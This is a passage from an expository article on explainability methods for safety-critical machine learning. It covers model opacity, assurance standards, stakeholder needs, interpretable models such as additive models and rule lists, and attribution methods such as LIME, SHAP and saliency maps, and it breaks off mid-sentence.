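# Explainability methods for safety-critical machine learning and the purposes they serve

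## What counts as an explanation of a machine-learning system, and who needs one?

An explainability method, or XAI method (for "explainable artificial intelligence"), is a technique that produces a human-readable account of a machine-learning model or one of its predictions. A prediction here means any output of a model, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a recommendation, or an instruction for a car to stop at a red light. Hospitals, courts and vehicle makers now use models whose workings nobody can follow by reading them, in places where a wrong output can injure people or deprive them of their liberty. Explainability methods are one response to that problem.

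### How a model comes to be opaque

In conventional software, a programmer writes out the steps that solve a problem. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) describes machine learning as starting from examples instead. In supervised learning, a widely used kind, developers collect examples with known answers. An algorithm runs these through the model, and a cost function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers test the model on examples not used in training.

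McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give a medical example. Intensive care staff must judge when a patient can come off a mechanical ventilator. The researchers trained neural networks (models built from layers of weighted sums) on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready within the next hour. They tuned the design on 229 further admissions and tested the networks on another 231, where they were right about 87% of the time.

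This procedure produces a long list of numbers, not a reason. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) describes why people struggle to reason with such a list. A large model may combine hundreds or thousands of inputs in such a complex way that there is no simple rule for whether raising one of them raises or lowers the output. For example, a faster heart rate might raise the score for one patient and lower it for another.

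A model's size is only one reason it can be hard to understand. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a model that predicts traffic jams from camera images and uses a very simple rule for one junction: activity in certain pixels means congestion later. If those pixels show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, a traffic engineer understands the rule at once and can guess when roadworks will make it fail. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule is just as simple, but no one can make sense of it. A model can also be opaque because its owner will not reveal how it works. Sokol and Flach (2021) conclude in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that opacity is a matter of degree and depends partly on what the observer already knows.

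### Why software assurance fits learned models badly

McDermid and colleagues call a system critical if it directly affects human well-being, life or liberty. That includes software that only advises. Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model from a military hospital in Beijing that uses brain scans and a few clinical details to predict whether a patient with a disorder of consciousness will recover within twelve months. It correctly predicted recovery for seven of eight validation patients who regained consciousness, even though doctors had given them scores below the level at which a family may legally withdraw life support. People still decide whether to withdraw life support, but a prediction of no recovery could change their decision.

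Engineers in aviation, road vehicles and nuclear power have an established way to gain assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system behaves as intended where it is used. They list the hazards, such as a car following another too closely, and derive requirements to control each one. They then refine these into requirements for individual pieces of software and verify each stage against the one above it. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The requirements can be very strict. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in a billion hours, for an aircraft function such as flight control.

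All of this presumes that someone can write the requirement down. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Rules only partly capture a category like this, which is a large part of why engineers turned to learning from examples. But the examples cannot replace the missing specification, which would cover every possible input. A training set covers only the cases someone happened to collect, and dangerous cases are often rare.

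Partial requirements are possible. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives one for a pedestrian detector, which may draw a box at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. This requirement specifies how tightly the box must fit but doesn't define what a pedestrian is.

Neural networks also weaken checks on the finished program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a network's weights have no human-readable meaning, so engineers cannot trace them back to a requirement. The paper adds that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100% on structural coverage, a standard measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised.

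Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, would still apply to software that lacks a specification or a readable implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification methods do, because inspections and walkthroughs need a person who can understand the implementation. These figures count methods and don't measure how much safety each one provides. Still, they indicate that the loss explanations might make up for is much more in inspection than in testing.

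The problem remains open. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote in 2024 that it would initially accept no supervised learning in airborne components at the two highest assurance levels. EASA (2026) told a conference of civil aviation directors in September that requirements may still not fully describe learned behaviour. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which is drafting a European aviation standard for machine learning, gives the end of December 2026 as its target date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that large general-purpose models draft candidate requirements, which engineers would then check for consistency and against evidence. McDermid and colleagues doubt that assurance for machine learning will ever be as rigorous as conventional assurance, and suggest that it may therefore come to rely more on explanations.

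### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation explains a model's prediction for one input, such as why it rates a particular patient ready to leave the ventilator. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across its inputs, including which measurements it relies on for patients in general.

An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough for its intended reader to follow directly, so it needs no separate explanation. For other models, developers can produce a post-hoc explanation by running a separate procedure on the trained model. The procedure is model-specific if it works only for one type of model, such as neural networks, and model-agnostic if it works for any type.

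Explanations can also arrive at different times, either before the prediction, with it, or afterwards. "Post-hoc" means after training, so a post-hoc explanation may well reach a doctor together with the prediction. How quickly an explanation is needed depends on the task. McDermid and colleagues needed one to two minutes on a modest computer to produce explanations for their ventilator networks, which might be acceptable on a hospital ward but would be too slow for a driver.

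### Who asks, and what for

McDermid and colleagues sort the people who may want an explanation into eight classes, by their relation to the system. Prediction recipients, such as patients, mortgage applicants and offenders in custody, are affected by a prediction but don't operate the system. End users, such as car drivers, operate the system and are affected by it. Expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, operate it on someone else's behalf and may have to answer for the outcome. Regulators approve the system. Service providers submit it for approval and vouch for it. Accident and incident investigators work out what went wrong, lawyers and courts settle who is liable, and insurers take on the financial risk, sometimes requiring stricter standards than the regulator does.

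These people want explanations for six purposes. Clarity about the model or its output comes first, since every other purpose depends on it. Compliance means showing that the system meets law, regulation or good practice. Confidence means deciding how far to rely on a prediction before acting. Consent and control covers cases such as a driver who must understand, in time to take over, why an automated car is handing back control. Challenge means contesting a prediction, and continual improvement means finding and fixing faults.

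The authors then match people to purposes in typical situations. The table condenses their scheme.

| Who | Situation | Purposes | When | Local or global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global |
| Service provider | Deploying a system | Confidence, compliance, some continual improvement | Before deployment | Global |
| Expert user | Using advice about someone else | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the prediction | Both |
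| End user | Using a service | Consent and control, challenge | With the prediction | Local |
| Prediction recipient | Living with an expert's decision | Challenge | With the prediction | Local |
| Accident investigator | Investigating an accident or incident | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After the event | Both |

Lawyers and courts have no row of their own because they would use much the same methods as investigators. Insurers have no row either. The patient's row is the thinnest and most debatable. It lists challenge as the only purpose, although patients are the ones who consent to treatment. It also places the explanation at the moment of prediction, while the paper says elsewhere that a challenge calls for one afterwards. Patients may need both, since they can object at the bedside or, through a lawyer, a year later.

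McDermid and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point. They drew the purposes from their own work with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical study to confirm how the classes and the purposes relate.

The evidence so far is patchy. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) draws on an earlier study that gave 16 stakeholders in safety-critical nuclear work scenarios and asked what they would want to know. This is the right kind of check, but it was small. The Royal Society reports on citizens' juries that met in 2018 and weighed explanation against accuracy in settings from stroke diagnosis to recruitment. Jurors cared more about an explanation where someone would need it to challenge a decision or change their own behaviour, which matches the patient's row.

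The row for expert users fits less well with a case that Nyrup and Robinson recount. Clinicians using a sepsis-detection tool had no interest in interpreting the cause of the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know about the system as a whole: what data the model used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

A list of who needs an explanation also determines who is left out. EASA names four groups whose roles require explanations: people who develop a system, certify it, work with it, or analyse afterwards what it did. Passengers are in none of these groups. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) finds the same pattern in medicine, where designers naturally build the explanation around the clinician who must respond to an alert, and so risk excluding the patient it concerns.

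### Describing a prediction and justifying it

Suppose an explainability method indicates that the ventilator model gave great weight to how alert a patient was. That describes how the prediction arose, but a relative who asks why the staff are taking the patient off the ventilator today wants good reasons for doing so. McDermid and colleagues call an account of such reasons a normative explanation and hold that XAI methods cannot supply one.

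Their argument depends on where the weight came from. Alertness received its weight because that weighting made the model more accurate, during training, on the records the developers had supplied. Asking whether alertness deserves the weight therefore means asking about people's choices of whose records to use, what the algorithm should optimise, and how high a score must be before the screen shows "ready". The threshold is the clearest example. The developer of an automated car may accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer pedestrians, and a cancer-screening programme has to decide how many missed tumours it will tolerate to reduce needless recalls. People make these trade-offs outside the model, so an account of its arithmetic cannot show that a trade-off is right, and the people who chose it have to defend it.

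The distinction between describing a model and justifying its output is somewhat blurred. Nyrup and Robinson mention a proposal by the philosopher Carlos Zednik that people subject to a decision need to know why the output is appropriate, meaning what regularities in the world make it a reliable guide. Proof of reliability is surely a reason to act on a prediction, though it comes from validation studies and requires little explanation of the model's inner workings. A description can also expose something nobody would be willing to justify. For example, if it shows that a model relies on patients' ethnicity, a regulator can ask the model's makers about that.

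### Good for whom, and for what?

An accurate description can still be useless to the person who receives it. Nyrup and Robinson base their pragmatic account of explanation on this point. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences its purpose requires. A system's explainability is therefore undefined until both the audience and the purpose are specified.

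They illustrate the idea with a fridge. Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he does not understand it and wishes Jill were there. He knows as much about the fridge as he did before, but his purpose is now to repair it.

The Beijing model's makers, for example, wrote that it "has good interpretability". They had grounds for this, since the model is a linear function of nine inputs, several of which correspond to brain networks that neuroscientists already study. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to researchers who want to relate it to other findings on consciousness. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model, or a doctor deciding what to tell a family, has to draw different inferences, so the claim needs a separate argument for them. Sometimes a simpler model or better training for its users would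 help more than additional information.

Recent work has largely adopted this view. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) ties an explanation to a stakeholder group, a context and a goal, and *GFGE* (2026) warns that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc output automatically meets the recipient's need. Nyrup and Robinson, however, disagree with accounts that start from what each audience wants, and ask instead what the audience should be able to do. For example, if a hospital found that its patients rarely ask how a model works, that would not settle whether patients should be able to question it.

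Nyrup and Robinson consider the objection that, on this view, anything could pass as a good explanation. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, want only a coherent story about the illness. An astrological account might then serve them well, and the definition would have to count it as good. They accept this, but reply that people rarely need only a coherent story. Relatives are normally owed a true account as well, which astrology can't give them. Nyrup and Robinson leave open whether, for the terminally ill, a meaningful story might sometimes matter more than an accurate one. They say this is a disagreement about ethics and should be argued on ethical grounds.

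## When is a model simple enough to be read directly?

The models usually considered interpretable are logistic regression, short decision trees, rule lists and generalised additive models. Any of these can grow too large to follow, so choosing one does not guarantee that a doctor or regulator will understand the model.

### Weights, rules and curves

Logistic regression gives each input a weight. To predict a patient's risk of death, the model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total in log-odds, and converts that total into a probability using p = 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A total of 0 means a 50% risk, and a total of −2.2 means about 10%. If an input's weight is positive, increasing the input raises the predicted risk; if the weight is negative, increasing the input lowers it. The drawback is that every effect on the total is a straight line, so an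 extra year of age adds the same amount at 30 as at 80 unless the developers cut age into bands by hand.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the tree reaches a prediction. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the reader checks in order. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete rule list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules by minimising the error rate plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

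A generalised additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability. The function g turns that probability into log-odds, b is a constant, and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data for one input. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

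In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues built such a model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. A clinician can read from its age curve how much each age contributes to the log-odds of death. The curve is flat at −0.27 below age 50, then rises to zero at about 70 and +0.35 by 86. If the baseline is −2.2 and every other input contributes nothing, a 40-year-old's total is −2.47, a risk of about 8%, and an 86-year-old's is −1.85, or about 14%.

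A clinician can also question details of the curve. Risk jumps at 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. It falls after 100, but very few patients were that old and the error bars are wide, so the fall is probably noise. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as heat maps. In one, cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

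### The asthma case

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.) But another method, which learned readable rules, had produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

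Asthma patients with pneumonia did die at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. They usually went straight to intensive care, which worked well, and Caruana (2017) adds that they often sought care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that made these patients low-risk.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed its error about asthma. Asthma patients there received the same intensive care and died less often, so a model that rated them as low risk scored better. Only data on asthma patients treated less intensively could have shown the error, and doctors cannot ethically withhold care to collect it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose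 treatment.

The project went ahead with logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could simply change the weight. They could also have corrected the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks had learned. The additive model later showed they were right to worry, because it also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the old neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody knew to look for it because the rule-based system had not learned it.

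Reading a model does not reveal why a pattern exists, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it is suspicious, and might miss a harmful pattern that looks plausible. Deleting a curve may not be enough to fix the problem. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, built an additive model that detected past heart attacks much less often in women than in men. Removing every term that involved sex reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to 4, because other inputs still carried information about sex. Adjusting the model's constant separately for men and women reduced it to 1.

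### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models and that post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. Opaque models are also awkward to use. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. COMPAS also does not account for how serious the current crime is, which a judge may not realise. Yet on data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list above had error rates similar to COMPAS's.

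Rudin argues that opaque models usually lack the large accuracy advantage that might justify these drawbacks, at least for tables of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results and fix the data brought much larger gains.

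Rudin also argues that a simple and accurate model probably exists for many problems. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. A finite dataset rarely identifies a single best model, so this set is often large and varied, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. The argument doesn't guarantee a simple and accurate model for any particular problem, and Rudin grants that finding one can take hard computation and a lot of expert time.

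The practical way to find out whether an interpretable model is good enough for a task is to try building one. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report the accuracy of their best interpretable model. That seems hard to object to, since without the comparison nobody knows how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

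### What the comparisons show

The strongest new competitors are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of synthetic tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) points out that they are opaque. *TabArena* (2025), a general benchmark, found them dominant on small datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), one of them, TabPFN-3, had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets.

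Clinical results are more mixed. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on eight datasets from a Chinese hospital. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used survey answers from 442,067 Americans. The table shows some of their results beside those from 2015.

| Task | Readable model | AUC | Opaque model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
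| Pneumonia death (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive | 0.858 | Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive | 0.783 | Boosted trees | 0.784 |
| Past heart attack (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | Additive | 0.843 | TabICL | 0.844 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, blood tests (Wu and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.831 | TabPFN | 0.887 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, heart ultrasound (Wu and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.785 | TabPFN | 0.784 |
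| Vein clots in intensive care (Wu and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.693 | TabPFN | 0.777 |

The two large gaps both come from a study whose only readable model was logistic regression. An additive model beat logistic regression on both tasks in 2015, so an additive model might have closed some of the gap here too. But the first stroke dataset has only 289 patients, and flexible curves need a lot of data. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risk was known and checked how closely each model's probabilities matched it. With 200 patients, the additive model did worst. Three foundation models mostly tied with a penalised form of logistic regression in the main scenarios. Across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the foundation models were clearly better in 25% to 38%, mostly small datasets with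 many inputs, and clearly worse in none.

In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) found that the best established model beat TabPFN on ten of twelve tasks, usually by less than 0.02. The winners were all ensembles of many trees, which are also too complex to read directly, so the result doesn't show that readable models perform as well as opaque ones. Readable models are sometimes less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), for example, reports 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one.

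It is hard to tell from the AUC alone whether a difference of 0.017 matters. Part of an opaque model's lead could come from patterns like the asthma one, which raise the score but endanger patients. The choice of inputs can also affect the AUC far more than the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two inputs that largely reflect an existing heart diagnosis, the AUC of all ten of their models fell by about 0.05.

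### Images

The case for opaque models is much stronger in imaging. An additive model gives each input its own curve, but a single pixel means almost nothing by itself, and a tumour is visible only in the relationships among many pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data where such complex interactions dominate.

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and she proposes a neural network with an extra layer of prototypes, which are small patches of training images. To identify a bird, the network measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble, say, a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the weighted similarities. The network computes its prediction from these comparisons, and such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. However,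 the network also learns what counts as similar, so a radiologist could see that it had matched a shadow to an earlier tumour and still not know what about the shadow mattered. Results on bird photographs are also weak evidence of how well the method would work on medical scans.

Image models need inspection as much as the pneumonia model did. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs.

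### Where readability runs out

A model can be too large to read directly. The 2015 readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, far too many to study one by one, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to the risk and showed the top six. This makes single predictions readable but leaves most of the model unexamined. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) likewise warn that people may struggle with a nominally interpretable model if it has too many inputs or very different kinds of them. They would still choose such a model over an opaque one that performs similarly.

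A subtler problem is that the model's division of risk among correlated inputs is partly arbitrary. For one patient, the four largest terms were the number of hospital stays ever, in the last year, in the last six months and in the last three months, which count many of the same stays. If the developers dropped one of these inputs and retrained the model, the other curves would change. This is one reason not to read a curve as the effect of changing its input.

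Sometimes the inputs do not mean what they appear to mean. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, meaning that staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data support the curve in that range. Engineered inputs can also be hard to understand, as the brain-network measures in the Beijing model would be for most patients' relatives.

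Readers also need some training. On a single curve, 0 means no change from the average, while a total score of 0 means a 50% chance of death. Caruana and colleagues chose graphs partly because some users dislike numbers, but their paper includes only worked examples, with no test of whether clinicians read the graphs correctly.

### Summarising a model that nobody can read

Developers who use an opaque model can still summarise it with permutation importance, which measures how much the model relies on each input. They record the model's accuracy, shuffle one input's values among the patients, and measure the accuracy again. The bigger the drop, the more the model relied on that input. This works for any model, but it doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. It could reveal that a model used asthma, for example, without revealing that asthma lowered the predicted risk.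 Correlated inputs are a problem here too. If two inputs carry the same information, the model can use one while the other is shuffled, so both may look unimportant. Shuffling can also create impossible patients, such as someone with ten hospital stays in the last six months and none in the last year.

A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a short decision tree, that developers train to reproduce the opaque model's predictions instead of the real outcomes. They then check how often the two models agree. Rudin objects that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell in which cases.

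Even close agreement does not show that the two models work the same way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, a linear surrogate could attribute to race effects that COMPAS computes from the other two.

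*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports more encouraging results. On its datasets, simple predictors built from explanations came close to the opaque model's accuracy. The paper also proves that one kind of surrogate, the sum of curves showing how the average prediction changes with each input, is the best possible additive summary when the inputs are independent. Inputs that describe patients are seldom independent, since age, kidney function and the number of past illnesses tend to be correlated.

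## How do explanation methods score the importance of each input?

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. McDermid and colleagues call this by far the most popular approach in explainability research. For example, a doctor who sees a predicted risk of 60% can use the scores to investigate which of the patient's measurements pushed it that high.

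For a linear model, the obvious score is the input's weight times its value. If a model adds 0.02 to the log-odds of death for each year of age, an 80-year-old scores 1.6 for age. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this kind of score implicitly compares the input with zero, which here means comparing the patient with a newborn. Compared with an average patient of 65, the same person scores only 0.3. The input or population used for comparison is called the baseline, and nearly every method in this section has one, whether or not its users chose it.

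Opaque models have no single weight for each input, so researchers score importance with two families of methods. Perturbation methods change the inputs and record how the prediction changes. Most of them work on any model, but they can be slow because the model must rerun after every change. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each input. They are usually much faster but need access to the internals of the model, which is normally a neural network.

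### LIME

Methods that change one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output reaches its maximum if either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off either one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they produced the whole output. The same would happen with a sepsis alarm that either a fever or a high white cell count could trigger, if the patient had both. To avoid this, a method has to change several inputs together.

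LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one input. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a clinical note or the patches of a scan.
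2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its predictions.
4. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted predictions. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

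L is the local misfit between g and the opaque model f. It equals the sum, over all the altered copies, of π × (f's prediction − g's prediction)², where π is the copy's weight. Ω penalises complexity, and in the paper's experiments it limits g to at most K parts, with K set to 10 in an image example. The weight is π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Someone has to choose σ. If it is very small, few copies have much weight and the scores are unstable. If it is large, one straight line has to fit regions where the model behaves differently.

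Explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find faults in a classifier they had trained to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME gave high scores to words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

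Another experiment tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier, trained on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Reliance on snow is an easy fault to spot, because snow fills whole patches of a picture and is obviously not part of a wolf.

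The linear model can also fit badly if the opaque model is highly nonlinear even near the patient's data. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the misfit and showing it to the user. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a linear model fitted to probabilities can predict impossible values such as 120%. Fitting it to log-odds avoids this, but the scores are then harder to relate to the percentage on the doctor's screen.

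### Shapley values

LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction, whereas Shapley values add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the baseline's. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players according to what each one contributed. Here the features are the players, and the difference in predictions is the winnings.

Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when it has only the features in the set S and the others take values from the reference population. With n features in all, feature i gets

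φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time in some order, recording how much the prediction changes when feature i appears, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

A hypothetical model uses blood pressure and lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, to predict a patient's risk of death. The predicted risk is 10% with neither input known, 25% with lactate alone, 20% with blood pressure alone and 60% with both. The inputs can be introduced in two orders, lactate first or blood pressure first.

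| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 points (10 to 25) | 35 points (25 to 60) |
| Blood pressure first | 40 points (20 to 60) | 10 points (10 to 20) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 27.5 points | 22.5 points |

The two scores, 27.5 and 22.5, sum to 50 points, which is the gap between 10% and 60%. Separately, the two abnormal values add 15 and 10 points, and their combination adds another 25. The Shapley value splits those 25 points equally between the two values, so the scores alone don't reveal the combined effect. To see it separately, developers can compute SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*.

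The argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms, which are properties a fair division should have. Efficiency means that the scores sum to the whole difference from the baseline. The dummy axiom means that a feature that never changes v scores zero. Symmetry means that two features that always add the same amount get equal scores. Linearity means that if one model is the average of two others, its scores are the averages of theirs.

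In 2017, Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and derived the same formula in a different way. One of its requirements is consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more.

An older method for trees fails this test. For example, suppose a model gives a disease score of 80 to people with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, in a population where all four combinations are equally common. The average score is 20, so someone with both symptoms has 60 points to explain. The older method assigns these points by following the order of checks in the tree. If the tree checks for fever first, fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. If the model then adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, cough matters more, so the tree checks for it first.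 The older method's score for cough drops from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the original 60 points, and the most common answer was an equal split. This is mild support at best, because the two symptoms play identical roles and almost anyone would try an equal split first.

### What it costs to compute them

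With 10 features there are 1,024 sets to evaluate, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Software therefore has to approximate the scores or exploit the model's structure.

KernelSHAP works on any model. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and changes the weights. A set with k of the M features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

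where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With 10 features, a set containing one feature gets 0.1 and a set containing five gets about 0.0014. A set with nine features also gets 0.1. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to any copy that has lost most of its parts. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the scores to add up.

KernelSHAP saves time by running this regression on a random sample of sets. It usually also makes a second approximation by filling in the missing features as if they were unrelated to the known ones. Chen and colleagues tested several sampling methods against exact answers. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each set with the set of all the remaining features converged fastest. With 280 features, methods that spend more samples on the features with the most variable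 effects did better.

TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, but it needs no random sampling. It passes through each tree once, tracking what share of all possible feature sets would lead to each leaf. For T trees with at most L leaves each, M features and maximum depth D, this reduces the running time from the order of T × L × 2^M to T × L × D². With 100 features and a depth of 10, 2^M is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. At that speed, developers can explain the prediction for every patient in a dataset, then average the absolute values of each feature's scores to rank the features across the whole dataset.

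TreeSHAP has two versions, which can give different scores. Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact values for a reference sample that the developer supplies. Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't need this sample. When a feature is missing, it follows both branches of the tree and weights each by the number of training cases that took it, which only roughly accounts for correlations between features. If developers report only that they used TreeSHAP, readers can't tell which comparison the scores are based on.

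### Gradient methods

The gradient of a network's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used this gradient to make saliency maps for images. In a linear model, a pixel's importance depends on the size of its weight. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient's values. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest value across the three colour channels. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training.

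A saliency map shows where a small change would alter the score most, but not in which direction, because it drops the gradient's sign. Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. For a linear model, this again gives the weight times the value, so the method has the same hidden baseline of zero.

Both methods fail when the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Consider the function

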